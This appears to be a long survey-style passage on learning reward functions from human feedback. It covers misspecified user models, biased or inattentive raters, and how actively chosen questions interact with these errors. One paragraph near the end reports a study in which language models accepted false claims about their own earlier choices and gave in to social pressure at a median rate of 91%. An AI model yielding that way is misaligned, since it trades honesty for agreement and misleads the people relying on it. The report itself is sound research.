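Whether choosing questions saves time also depends on how long each answer takes. Suppose it takes 20 seconds to choose a question and no time to draw one at random. If another AI model answers in one second, a chosen question saves time only if it replaces more than 21 random ones. If a human expert needs ten minutes for each answer, choosing saves time if it avoids about one answer in 30.

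## What happens to the learned reward when people answer differently

A learner can use a user model to predict answers when choosing a question. It can also use the model to interpret the person's real answer, by working out which reward functions make that answer probable, or to replace the person with simulated answers that it treats as real.

The harm from a wrong model of the person depends on how the learner uses it. If the learner uses the model to choose questions, it may waste the person's time. If it uses the model to interpret answers, it may learn the wrong reward from honest answers. If it uses the model in place of the person, it learns the reward implied by the model's answers, and more simulated answers will not correct the error.

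Cui and Niekum's algorithm, ARC, uses the same formula to choose questions and to interpret answers. It discards its imagined labels once it has chosen a trajectory, so only the person's real labels count as evidence about the reward. If ARC kept the imagined labels, it would become more confident without asking anyone. In the vase example at β = 2, two imagined "good" labels for carrying the vase to the centre would raise the probability that the person wants it there from 0.5 to 0.78.

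### How real critiques can depart from the model

ARC's model allows for random mistakes, which become more common as β falls. Real people also depart from the model in systematic ways:

| What the person does | Example | What ARC assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooks a feature | They watch the vase and miss the robot's elbow brushing a candle | Everything that affects the reward affects the verdict |
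| Judges the outcome, not the action | The robot swings the vase over a stone floor, nothing breaks, and they say "good" | The verdict depends on the reward to expect from the action |
| Looks only a step or two ahead | They approve of a short cut that leaves the robot stuck behind a chair | The verdict takes all later rewards into account |
| Changes standards | They accept a wobbly placement at first and reject it after ten steady ones | The standard stays the same |
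| Compares with options the learner did not consider | They say "bad" because they expected the robot to use both arms | The person compares only the actions in the robot's model |

No value of β describes these habits, so the user model is misspecified for such a person. Lowering β only makes the learner give every answer less weight.

Whether people judge outcomes or actions also matters when they compare two short stretches of behaviour. Most learners assume that people prefer the stretch with the higher partial return, the sum of the rewards within it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that this rule can favour a bad decision with a lucky outcome, such as buying a lottery ticket that wins. It proposes that people instead prefer the stretch with less regret, meaning the one whose decisions gave up less expected reward.

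The two rules can predict opposite answers even when chance plays no part. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) used a delivery game in which each move loses 1 point, a coin earns 1 and reaching the goal earns 50. Suppose the goal is six moves away. A driver who spends three moves heading away from the goal and collecting two coins scores −1 over those moves and can finish with at most 40 points. A driver who spends three moves heading straight for the goal scores −3 but can finish with 44. With β = 1, the partial return rule predicts that people will prefer the moves that collect coins 88% of the time, and the regret rule predicts 2%.

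ARC's formula belongs with the regret rule because it compares the Q-values of actions in the same state. Subtracting the best Q-value from each one gives the negative of that action's regret and leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* reports that the regret rule predicted people's preferences better in a grid game, and that rewards learned with it tended to produce better behaviour. This is mildly encouraging for ARC, although the participants compared pairs and did not label single actions.

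Short foresight is harder to fix with a formula, because the person may predict the consequences wrongly. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes the value people expect an interaction to have from the value they later find it had. In its theoretical analysis, feedback given with hindsight generally leads to a better-aligned system. But hindsight about a single run can mislead, since that run may have gone well by luck.

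### When a nearly correct model gives the wrong reward

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked how far a small error in the user model can distort the learned reward. They measured the model's error as the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the person's choices from the predicted ones.

The first result is pessimistic and applies when the person chooses from a continuous range of actions. For any assumed model, any set of observed actions and any error size, however small, a person could differ from the model by less than that amount and the learner would still get their reward badly wrong. The mistake can be at least half the largest one that the range of possible rewards allows. The published theorem gives a larger constant, which can't hold if the learned value lies in the middle of the range.

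Hong and colleagues illustrate this with a person who picks a number between 0 and 1. The person's reward depends on a parameter θ, so that they want low numbers if θ is near 0 and high numbers if it is near 1. The learner assumes the person follows the usual exponential rule, and they do, except when θ is below 0.001. Then they are about a billion times as likely as the rule predicts to pick a number in one tiny interval.

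Suppose this interval lies close to 1 and the person picks a number in it. The learner concludes that θ is near 1, because high numbers are more probable when it is. But θ is actually near 0, because the exception applies only then. The model is wrong about this choice, though it is almost perfect on average. If the interval is 10⁻¹² wide, the person picks a number in it only about six times in 10,000, and the divergence from the model is about 0.02 bits.

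Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the exception has to fall exactly where the data are. A critique has only two possible answers, so the exception can't be confined to a tiny interval of answers. But something similar can happen if the model assigns one of the answers a probability near zero.

In ARC's model with β = 200, the chance that a person approves the worse of two actions whose Q-values differ by 0.1 is 2 in a billion. Someone who makes this mistake once in 1,000 times differs from the model by only 0.017 bits per answer. Yet a single mistake multiplies the odds in favour of a reward function that ranks the two actions the other way round by about 485 million, when the correct factor for this person would be 999.

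### When a better model guarantees a better reward

The second result of Hong and colleagues is reassuring, but it needs an assumption called strong log-concavity. For each possible action, take the logarithm of its probability and plot it against the reward parameters. The curve must form a single hill that bends downwards everywhere by at least some amount c > 0. Then

average of ‖θ̂ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) D,

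where θ holds the true reward parameters, θ̂ the learned ones, and D is the average divergence between person and model, in nats, over the states the person visits. (One nat is about 1.44 bits.)

With a very large amount of data, the reasoning is short:

1. The learner picks the θ̂ under which its model fits the person's choices best.
2. No model can fit the choices better, on average, than the person's own probabilities. The learner's model with the true θ falls short of that ideal by exactly D, so θ̂ can fit better than θ by at most D.
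3. Because the hill bends by at least c, moving from θ̂ to θ worsens the fit by at least (c/2)‖θ̂ − θ‖². This cannot exceed D, which gives the bound.

The published proof is also meant to establish the bound for small data sets, but one step treats choices made under the true reward as if the person had made them under the learned one. The large-data argument doesn't need this step.

If c is 2 and D is 0.01, the typical distance between the learned and true parameters is at most 0.1. The bound on the squared distance is proportional to D, so to guarantee a distance ten times smaller, a designer would have to make D a hundred times smaller.

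Hong and colleagues found a simple 3 by 3 grid that violates log-concavity. In this grid, moving up from the centre is best if the reward parameter is low or high, but not in between. Log-concavity does often seem natural, though. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate has become more rewarding.

Critiques can violate the theorem's condition just as easily. Suppose a robot moves at medium speed and the person says "bad". They might want it to go slower or faster, so "bad" is likely if their preferred speed is low or high and unlikely if it is medium. The probability curve then has two peaks, and the theorem gives no guarantee. A critique also tests only some of the reward's features. Even a curve with a single peak is flat in the directions the question doesn't test, so the learner would need varied questions before the large-data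 argument could apply.

Hong and colleagues tested the relationship in small grids and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The unknown was the reward for reaching a goal in the grids and the position of the pad in Lunar Lander. They simulated people who underestimated the chance of slipping, undervalued later rewards, misjudged the engine's power or were still learning to play. In each case, a small divergence came with a small error in the learned reward.

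The researchers also had ten people play Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate their pooled play. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers made the learner's model of the player more like this program, the learned position of the landing pad became more accurate. This is evidence that improving a user model is worthwhile, but each experiment had only one unknown parameter, and pooling the play obscured differences between players.

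The theory is less helpful for deciding whether a particular model is good enough. Hong and colleagues give an upper bound on D for cases where the person discounts later rewards more than the model assumes. In one of their grids, with five actions and a largest reward of 3, the bound would be 1,200 nats if the person had γ = 0.9 and the model used γ = 0.98. The true divergence could be tiny, but we couldn't tell that from the bound.

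### Mistaking short foresight for a preference

A learner with the wrong user model can end up further from the truth than if it had ignored the person. Suppose a robot can put a vase on a nearby stool, which the person values at 1, or carry it to the table, which takes three more steps. The robot thinks the person is equally likely to value the table at 2 or at 0.5. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, carrying the vase to the table is worth 1.46 in the first case and 0.36 in the second.

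A person who looks only one step ahead sees the reward from the stool but not the one from the table. With β = 2, they call the stool good 88% of the time, whatever they think of the table, so their answer contains no information about it. The robot assumes full foresight, so it expects to hear "good" with probability 0.29 if the table is worth 2 to the person and 0.78 if it is worth less. After three "good" answers, the robot lowers its probability that the table is worth 2 from 0.5 to 0.05. If the table is worth 2, the robot's estimate is now worse than when it started.

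In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied this kind of mistake with simulated people who each had a known bias, such as short foresight, optimism, or the belief that they could control chance events. One learner was given the bias, while another assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10, the exponential rule used throughout Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning.

The main test used 20 random decision problems, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. Each learner's score was its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the true reward function. If all 64 start equally probable, a learner that ignores the evidence has a log loss of 6 bits. Assuming that people are Boltzmann-rational could produce a higher loss than ignoring the evidence, and it also made reward inference much worse in a driving simulation.

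With the correct model, by contrast, some biases made the person more informative than a perfectly rational one. In the driving task, a car had to merge into another lane, and the learner had to work out which of four weights the driver put on speed. The drivers planned three, five or seven steps ahead:

| Driver's planning horizon | Information gained, out of 2 bits |
|---|---|
| 3 steps | 1.00 |
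| 5 steps | 0.81 |
| 7 steps | 0.006 |

The drivers with the longest horizon merged in much the same way however much they cared about speed. Those with shorter horizons left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, so their behaviour revealed their preference. A bias therefore need not destroy information about the reward, provided the learner can recognise the bias.

Chan and colleagues found that, in many cases, a learner that knew the kind of bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Even a learner that confused two kinds of short-sightedness did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. But each simulated person had only one bias, while real people have a mixture, including some that researchers haven't yet identified.

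### Options the person never considered

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies robots that are wrong about which options a person is choosing from. In one example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they haven't noticed a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes they saw both concludes that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

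In the worst case, the robot learns the opposite of what the person wants. Suppose a person wants to cross a grid quickly and avoid lava, but thinks of only two routes, both long and full of lava. They demonstrate the one with slightly less lava. The robot doesn't know about the route they rejected and assumes that they considered several shorter routes with less lava. Compared with those, the demonstrated route is the longest and has the most lava, so the robot infers that the person wants a long route with a lot of lava.

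The calculation is easy to follow with invented numbers. The person considers a route with 20 steps and 8 squares of lava and one with 20 steps and 7 squares, and demonstrates the second. The robot's list contains the demonstrated route, a route with 14 steps and 3 squares of lava, and one with 10 steps and 1 square. Each step and each square of lava is worth either 1 or −1, the four combinations are equally probable, and β is 1. The table shows the robot's belief after the demonstration:

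| What the person wants | With the person's real options | With the robot's list | With the robot's list plus the rejected route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little lava, short route (true) | 0.37 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Little lava, long route | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Much lava, short route | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Much lava, long route | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.29 |

If the robot uses the right options, it learns a little about lava and nothing about length, since both routes were equally long. If it uses its own list, it almost rules out the true reward. Adding the rejected route to that list corrects the mistake about lava, because the robot now knows that the person avoided something worse, but it still concludes that the person likes long routes. Freedman and colleagues found the same pattern in their example.

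They also drew the two sets of options at random in four grids and measured how much reward the robot lost by using the wrong set. The median loss was zero for every kind of mismatch, because the robot's best route often stayed the same. When the person had missed the best option on the robot's list and the robot had missed some of the person's options, the average loss was 2.06 and the largest was 24.7. The average was 0.23 when the robot's list contained all of the person's options but the person had still missed the best option on it.

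Such gaps can occur even when the person is careful. In another simulation, the person took "goal" to mean the place where a route should end, so they never considered a route that avoided the lava and stopped elsewhere, although it was better. The robot assumed they had considered and rejected that route, so it learned a badly wrong reward.

A critique has the same weakness. If the person calls the best available action bad because they imagine the robot has an ability it lacks, ARC shifts its belief towards reward functions under which a worse action is best.

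### From demonstrations to critiques

Hong, Chan, Freedman and their colleagues studied demonstrations, and the learner didn't choose questions in any of their experiments. Their results are still relevant to ARC because it also infers the reward through a user model. If that model is systematically wrong, a good rule for selecting questions doesn't correct the inference.

The size of the damage does not carry over from demonstrations to critiques. A critique usually contains less information than a demonstration, so misreading one may do less harm, unless β is very high. The linear bound also averages the model's error over the states the person visits. With active learning, it would have to average over the questions the learner asks, and the model may be less accurate on those questions than on others.

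### Tests with real people

The most direct recent evidence comes from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues. They taught participants the rewards of the delivery game, so the right answer was known, and asked them to compare stretches of driving. Some participants saw the regret of each stretch, some saw its partial return, and a control group saw neither. After filtering, the study had 124 participants.

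Participants who saw a number gave answers that fitted the corresponding rule better than the control group's answers (p < 0.01 for both rules). The rewards learned from their answers also led to near-optimal driving more often, except with the largest training sets under the partial return rule, where the two groups did equally well. Since all participants had learned the same rewards, the improvement suggests that the usual mismatch between people and user models makes the rewards inferred from their answers worse.

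Answers that fit a rule more closely did not always lead to better learned rewards, though. In a second experiment, with ten participants per group, the researchers taught people to follow one of the rules themselves. Both groups' answers fitted their rule better than the control group's (p < 0.01), but only the regret group's answers improved the learned rewards. The partial return group's answers led to comparatively poor ones. This may be because partial return doesn't always contain enough information to identify the reward, as *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* showed mathematically.

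Ratings of single trajectories are closer to critiques. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated trajectories from simulated control tasks. Unlike the simulated raters, they often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar total rewards. The participants may have been inconsistent or cared about something that the programmed reward left out. In the second case, a learner that treats all variation as noise would miss what they cared about.

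In two other recent studies, the system chose which questions to ask real people. Participants in *CRED* (2026) received instructions that defined the true reward, such as a warning that crossing grass may use more energy, and then answered six preference questions per task. They found CRED's questions easier to evaluate and less mentally demanding. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, participants saw three trajectories that illustrated the true reward and then answered ten questions in each of two tasks, and the system updated its belief after every answer. Because the true reward was specified in advance, both studies can measure the learned reward's accuracy. But an error could come from a wrong user model, a poor question or too few answers. People who have just been told what they are supposed to want may also answer more consistently than they would at home.

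People's preferences may not be firmly settled. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI responses and explain their choices. In a fifth of the trials, the explanation page secretly showed the rejected response as the chosen one. Participants missed 91% of the swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected response. This suggests that people's explanations are weak evidence of why they chose something. It doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because the swap came after the choice.

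Wu swapped some of the labels in a set of preference data and trained reward models on it to find out how much wrong labels matter. In a model with 86 million parameters, the average difference in reward between preferred and rejected responses halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong. In a model with 2 billion parameters, it halved at about 33%. Accuracy, the usual test, hardly revealed the problem, falling by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were swapped.

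Swapping labels did much more damage on the pairs that were hardest to tell apart. With 30% of the labels swapped, the smaller model reversed 40% of its preferences when the swaps were on the closest pairs and 23% when they were on the clearest ones. People probably do make more mistakes on close pairs, but they would label some of those pairs correctly, whereas Wu reversed every label in the chosen group.

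The instability remains when language models replace people. Wu told fifteen models, none of them among today's strongest, that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine almost always objected, while the other six accepted the false claim in 4% to 33% of trials. For some models, objecting depended on seeing their earlier reasoning. Without it, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. When Wu instead used explicit social pressure to get the models to change their answers, they gave in at a median rate of 91%.

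Simulated users can also differ from real people in an important way even when they are realistic in most others. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) compared them with 45 people who worked with AI assistants in a cooking simulator. The simulated users reproduced most of the differences between kinds of people, including how much they trusted the assistant and how they felt about interruptions, but they spoke to the assistant much more often than the real participants. A system developed with such users could learn to treat silence as approval, and then misread real people who say less.

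## How a wrong user model affects the choice of questions

If a wrong user model affected only which questions the robot chose, the robot might waste some questions, but its choices would not bias what it learned.

This follows from Bayes' rule. After questions q₁, q₂, … and answers a₁, a₂, …, the belief is

P(R | record) ∝ P(R) × Π P(a_i | q_i, R) × Π P(q_i | earlier questions and answers).

The last product is the probability that the robot asked these questions. The robot picked each question using only its own record, so this product is the same for every reward function and cancels when the robot rescales its belief. The probability that the robot decided to stop cancels for the same reason. Suppose a faulty selection rule makes the robot show trajectory Y ten times, although the person is equally likely to call it good or bad under both R1 and R2. The ten answers are wasted, but the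 robot still gives R1 and R2 a probability of one half each.

This protection disappears when the same wrong model also interprets the answers, as in ARC. In *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025), Tang, Sloman and Kaski describe how a wrong model affects both the choice of questions and the interpretation of answers in active learning.

### Does selection make errors worse?

The robot picks the question whose answers it expects to change its belief about the reward most, so misreading an answer to that question can cause a large error in the belief. In the earlier four-trajectory example, one "good" about X multiplies the odds of R1 over R2 by 9, while one "good" about W multiplies them by only 1.8.

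But the robot also learns more from a correct answer about X. If mistakes are equally common on all questions, and the robot knows roughly how common they are, X is still the better choice. Selection can even reduce mistakes slightly, as it did in the simulations by Bıyık and colleagues. The argument against selection therefore holds only if the robot tends to choose questions on which its user model is unusually inaccurate.

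A robot with a wrong user model can overestimate how much its chosen question will tell it, because it picks the question with the highest score. Suppose ten questions would each provide 0.3 bits, but the user model overrates five of them and underrates the other five. The robot will always pick one of the overrated five. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) describes this effect, in which information gain computed under a wrong model may favour questions that look highly informative but turn out not to be.

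Informative questions can also be strange. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) shows a driving question generated by information gain. In one option, the car repeatedly crashes into another vehicle. In the other, it leaves the road and drives backwards. The answer would indicate something about how much the person cares about collisions and lanes, but a user model that fits choices between ordinary drives may not fit this choice. Katz and colleagues used a different selection rule to get realistic trajectories.

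One argument for active selection is that surprising answers will expose a wrong user model. Questions on which the reward functions disagree are also the strictest tests of that model. Suppose the person answers at random and calls X good ten times out of twenty. The probability of this split is about 6 in a million under either reward function, so the model is clearly wrong, whereas the same answers about Y would look normal.

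Surprising answers can reveal that the user model is wrong, but only if the robot checks for them. Bayes' rule compares reward functions with one another, and rescaling their probabilities to sum to one hides how badly all of them predicted the answers. The robot therefore has to record separately how probable each answer was. Even then, it can't detect a mistake in the user model that produces exactly the answers one of the reward functions predicts.

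### A feature the person overlooks

Suppose in X the robot puts the vase in the right place but brushes a candle with its elbow. The user model predicts that the person will call X good with probability 0.9 under R1, where they don't mind this, and 0.1 under R2, where they do. R2 is true, but the person is watching the vase and doesn't notice the elbow touch the candle, so they say "good" 90% of the time.

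As in the earlier example of the stopping rule, two such answers raise the probability of R1 to 0.988 and cut the predicted gain to 0.030 bits, so the robot stops asking. The robot therefore stops once it has received one verdict two more times than the other. For this person, "good" reaches that lead first 98.8% of the time, after an average of 2.4 questions, which leaves the robot almost certain of the wrong reward.

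Showing X again, however many times, would not reveal the mistake, because the person's answers fit R1 perfectly. The robot now predicts "good" with probability 0.89, and the person says it with probability 0.9.

A close-up of the elbow could reveal it, because the person would then notice the contact and say "bad" 90% of the time. But in the user model, the person also saw the elbow in X, so the close-up has the same probabilities as X and its predicted gain is again only 0.030 bits.

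If a designer makes the robot show the close-up twice anyway, and the person says "bad" both times, the robot's belief returns to an even split. The four answers together have a probability of 0.8% under either reward function, but a person who misses the elbow in X and sees it in the close-up would give them 66% of the time. When the answers are this unlikely under every reward function, the user model is probably wrong.

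*Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) analyses a similar problem mathematically. It considers two possible worlds whose rewards differ only in situations where the feedback is misleading. If each answer is almost equally probable in both worlds, a limited number of answers can't reliably show which world is real, even if the learner chooses each question based on earlier answers. The learner can avoid this problem if it can direct its questions to the misleading situations. The robot in the example could do that by showing the close-up, but it doesn't know that it needs to.

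The designer could fix this by adding the person's possible inattention to the user model. Suppose the model includes a one in five chance that the person misses the elbow every time they see X but would notice it in a close-up. The robot then shows the close-up first, because its predicted gain is 0.53 bits and X's is 0.33. Even if the robot had heard "good" twice about X, it would give R1 a probability of only 0.83. The close-up would then have a predicted gain of 0.32 bits, compared with 0.001 for showing X again, and one "bad" would make R2 more probable than R1. This corrects both the interpretation and the choice of questions, but only for habits the designer has thought of.

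### When random questions do better

Statisticians study the same problem in Bayesian experimental design, where an experiment corresponds to a question and its result to an answer. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) simulates learners whose models are right or wrong in a known way.

In the simplest test, the learner predicted one number from another, and the true relationship was a curve. When the model allowed for curves, choosing experiments by information gain led to faster learning than choosing them at random, though both methods ended up equally accurate. Choosing by information gain ended up less accurate than choosing at random when the model allowed only straight lines.

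When fitting a straight line, the most informative points are at the two ends of the range. Two accurate points there determine the line well if the relationship really is linear. But if it is a curve such as y = x² between 0 and 1, a line through the two ends has a typical error of 0.18, while the best possible line has an error of 0.07. Random points are spread over the whole range, so a line fitted to them is closer to the best one.

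In this test, the chosen points did not depend on earlier results, because the formula for information gain in a linear model doesn't use them. So a wrong model and an unrepresentative set of questions are enough for active choice to do harm, even when wrong beliefs from earlier results don't lead to worse questions.

Sloman and colleagues also simulated people who accepted or declined gambles, such as an even chance of winning or losing $10. The learner assumed that people follow expected utility theory, weighting the value of each outcome by its probability. When the simulated people did so, active choice was faster and both methods predicted almost as well as possible.

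Other simulated people followed cumulative prospect theory, a better description of real choices, in which people distort probabilities and feel losses more strongly than gains. After 100 questions, predictions of their answers to the full set of 200 gambles were less accurate when the questions were chosen actively than when they were chosen at random. This disadvantage tended to grow with the error in the model.

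The gambling test is the most relevant to reward learning because the learner inferred preferences using a wrong user model. However, the test measured how well the learner predicted answers, and a learner can predict some answers badly and still choose the right behaviour.

*On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) found that the bias from selecting data can hurt simple models such as linear regression but can help neural networks generalise better. The warning from Sloman and colleagues therefore applies most directly to robots that learn a weighted sum of a few features.

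The form of the reward function can also limit how much well-chosen questions help. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) simulated a robot that learned a person's preferences through comparisons. To reduce the error in predicted preferences to 10%, the robot needed an estimated 958 random questions, 563 chosen by information gain, or 413 chosen by a rule called Boundary Lookahead. Noisy answers increased both the number of questions needed and the relative advantage of choosing them actively. With a linear reward function, however, the error levelled off above 10% even under Boundary Lookahead, while a more flexible model continued to improve.

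If actively choosing questions doesn't help, that doesn't prove the user model is wrong. Oh and colleagues attribute their negative result to what language models have already learned, though they say the result might differ for models with 70 billion parameters or more.

### More cautious selection rules

Tang and colleagues designed a selection rule for wrong models. They start from three quantities: the truth f\*, the best prediction f̄ that the model can make, and the prediction f̂ that the learner makes after its questions. The average squared error splits into three parts:

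average of (f̂ − f\*)² = average of (f̄ − f\*)² + average of (f̂ − f̄)² + 2 × average of (f̄ − f\*)(f̂ − f̄).

The choice of questions can't change the first part, which comes from the model itself. The second part is zero when the learner has found its model's best prediction. The third can be positive or negative. Suppose the truth is 10 and the model's best prediction is 8. A learner that predicts 9 has a squared error of 4 + 1 − 4 = 1, because its two errors partly cancel. A learner that predicts 7 has a squared error of 4 + 1 + 4 = 9.

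The new rule, R-IDeA, multiplies expected information gain by two other terms. One favours questions that make the whole set more like the situations where the learner will have to make predictions. The other aims to find questions where the errors cancel. Since f̄ is unknown, the learner trains a second predictor to fit the same answers but make different predictions from the first, and favours questions on which the two predictions differ widely.

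R-IDeA made the most accurate predictions in three simulated tasks with wrong models: fitting a line to a curve, locating sources of sound, and timing blood samples after a dose of a drug. In the last two tasks, its questions were the least representative, so more representative questions do not always lead to more accurate predictions.

The term for cancelling errors measures only the size of the disagreement, not its direction. Predictions of 7 and 9 are equally far from 8, but one is much better than the other. The experiments support the rule better than this part of the theory does, but they did not involve people or preferences.

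*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* treats the choice of question as a game against an opponent who picks the least helpful model within a set distance of the assumed one. The distance is limited because otherwise the opponent could make every answer meaningless. This method doesn't help in the candle example, because the user model assigns the same probabilities to X and the close-up. Their worst-case scores are therefore equal at any distance, and the robot still has no reason to choose the close-up.

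*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) changes both how the learner interprets answers and how it chooses questions. It replaces the probability of each answer with a loss, which measures how badly a hypothesis fits that answer. In the paper's experiments, this method performed as well as the standard one when the model was right and tended to do better when the model was wrong.

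*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes choosing the feedback that guarantees the largest reduction in worst-case error, whatever the person answers. This protects against unhelpful answers but assumes that the robot interprets answers correctly.

A simpler precaution is to assume that people are less reliable than they seem, which in most user models means lowering β. Sloman and colleagues found that assuming more noise reduced the harm from active choice, and removed it in the straight-line test. When they kept the original questions and changed only the assumed noise, the improvement was nearly the same, so it came from less confident predictions rather than better questions. Lower confidence helps a robot that waits or asks again when uncertain, but a robot that always acts on the most probable reward function may behave as before.

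The robot could also treat β as unknown, which Sloman and colleagues leave to future work. In the candle example, this would only delay the mistake. Suppose the robot initially considers the person's answers equally likely to follow the user model or to be random. After nine "good" answers out of ten about X, it gives R1 a probability of 0.98 and is 95% sure that the person is reliable, because it takes the consistency of the answers as evidence that they are accurate.

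### Testing the model with separate questions

Sloman and colleagues recommend mixing in some exploratory questions, though they did not test this. A few of these would not correct the robot's belief in the candle example, because it would still misread the answers about X. If it alternated between X and the close-up, the answers would cancel out on average, so it would have to show the close-up more than half the time to settle on R2. But the robot could detect that something is wrong from even a few close-ups, if it compares the answers with its predictions.

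Katz and colleagues did this kind of check with real people. Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 actively chosen questions about the Driver task, then 75 test questions that were the same for everyone. The researchers used the first 100 answers to add one new feature, learned by a neural network, to a hand-designed reward function. The new feature improved predictions on the test questions by 2% to 21% for every driver except one, whose predictions were already the most accurate without it.

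Separate test questions can therefore show that a reward function leaves out something a person cares about. They also add a lot of work, since each driver answered 75% more questions than the learning required, and they can only find errors in the situations they cover. Katz and colleagues generated the test trajectories by optimising for random weights on the hand-designed features, so the tests might not have included behaviour that no such weights produce. In the candle example, a hundred test questions like X would make the robot's predictions look excellent.

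### Choosing whom to ask

If one person misses the elbow, another may notice it. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023), the robot chooses whom to ask. It draws a pair of options at random, calculates the expected accuracy of its belief after each person's answer, and asks the person for whom that accuracy is highest. The method assumes that the robot knows everyone's β.

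Sometimes a less reliable person is the better one to ask. Suppose the robot knows that A is better than B but not whether the difference in reward is 0.5 or 3. Someone with β = 50 will pick A in either case, so the robot learns nothing. Someone with β = 1 will pick A 62% of the time if the difference is 0.5 and 95% of the time if it is 3, so the answer gives the robot about 0.13 bits of information. Barnett and colleagues report that their method does better than always asking the most reliable person.

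This advantage depends on knowing β. If the person has β = 3 but the robot assumes β = 1, a difference of 0.5 will look like a difference of 1.5. The answers depend only on β multiplied by the difference, so the robot can't tell a more reliable person from a larger difference.

In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (2023), Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues also let the robot decide when to ask. Planning several steps ahead, it chooses at each step whether to act to collect reward or give up some reward to ask a person. They also give a way to estimate β from people's answers. In a simulated task where the robot recommended academic conferences with the help of three professors, their method did better than asking only during a fixed initial period and than a version that couldn't choose between the professors.

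The choice of professor was easy, though. The professors had β values of 0, 0.01 and 50, and all answered for free. The first answered at random, the second would pick the best kind of paper over the worst only 52% of the time, and the third would almost never make a mistake.

Both methods assume that people all want the same thing and differ only in reliability. This assumption could make an overlooked feature harder to find. Suppose four people miss the elbow and call X good, while a fifth notices it and calls X bad. If the robot estimates each person's β from how well their answers fit the reward it has learned from the group, it will conclude that the fifth person answers at random and stop asking them, even though only they saw the problem.

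### Showing what the robot has learned

The argument from Bayes' rule leaves out that questions can also change what the person thinks. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) gives the example of a robot that puts away dishes. It already knows where to stack them but not how high to carry them. The most informative question compares a low trajectory that stacks the dishes with a high one that doesn't. A person who sees this may conclude that the robot is still confused about stacking. They might then answer to correct its stacking, and the robot would take the answer to be about height.

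Habibian and colleagues give the robot a model of what people infer from its questions. A question chosen only to reveal what the robot has learned would show two trajectories that both stack the dishes but carry them at slightly different heights. The robot would learn little from the answer. A question that balances revealing and learning shows one trajectory that stays low and another that starts high and then comes down, with both ending in a correct stack.

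Simulations, online surveys and in-person studies tested the method. People learned no more about the robot's learning from purely informative questions than from random ones, and the robot learned no more from purely revealing questions than from random ones. Questions that balanced the two aims let the robot learn as quickly as with existing methods while keeping the person informed.

This gives people a chance to notice a mistake before the robot acts on it. If the elbow brushes the candle in both trajectories, an attentive person may realise that the robot treats this as acceptable. But someone who missed the elbow the first time may miss it again. The robot now also depends on a second model of the person, which could be wrong too.

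### Telling people what to look at

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) develops a method to find features that people may have overlooked. For example, a person demonstrating how to carry a cup past a laptop may keep the cup upright every time but pass the laptop at very different distances. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too focused on the cup to think about it. In the user model, each feature's effect is its reward weight multiplied by a β for that feature, so the demonstrations would look the same whichever of the two was zero.

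The robot measures how much each feature varies across the person's demonstrations and compares this with simulated demonstrations in which the feature did or did not matter. It then tells the person which features it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations. Merker and colleagues report that this recovered the reward significantly better than requesting demonstrations at random. But the method could miss a habit that never varies. If a person's usual route brings the elbow close to the candle, that distance will hardly change, and the robot may conclude that the person chose it deliberately.

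*Asking Smarter Questions*, by the same three researchers, applies the idea to preferences. The robot first corrects what it learned from demonstrations. It keeps its belief about the features that the person taught well, becomes uncertain again about the overlooked ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones hardly matter. Choosing questions by information gain then favours those about the overlooked features. In simulation, starting from this corrected belief improved the reward of the robot's chosen trajectories over the standard method by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten.

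The robot can also explain which features it is unsure about and ask the person to focus on them. In the user study, each of the twelve participants tried all four combinations: with and without the corrected belief, and with and without the explanations. In the table, a larger F means a clearer effect relative to the variation between participants.

| What the study measured | Effect tested | F(1, 11) | p |
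|---|---|---|---|
| Reward after ten questions | Corrected belief | 126.68 | < 0.001 |
| Reward after ten questions | Explanation | 71.92 | < 0.001 |
| Reward after ten questions | Extra benefit of combining them | 15.33 | 0.002 |
| Ease of answering | Explanation | 15.31 | 0.002 |
| Understanding the purpose of questions | Explanation | 6.66 | 0.026 |
| Ability to express what the robot needs to learn | Explanation | 2.96 | 0.113 |
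| Overall workload | Explanation | 16.37 | 0.002 |

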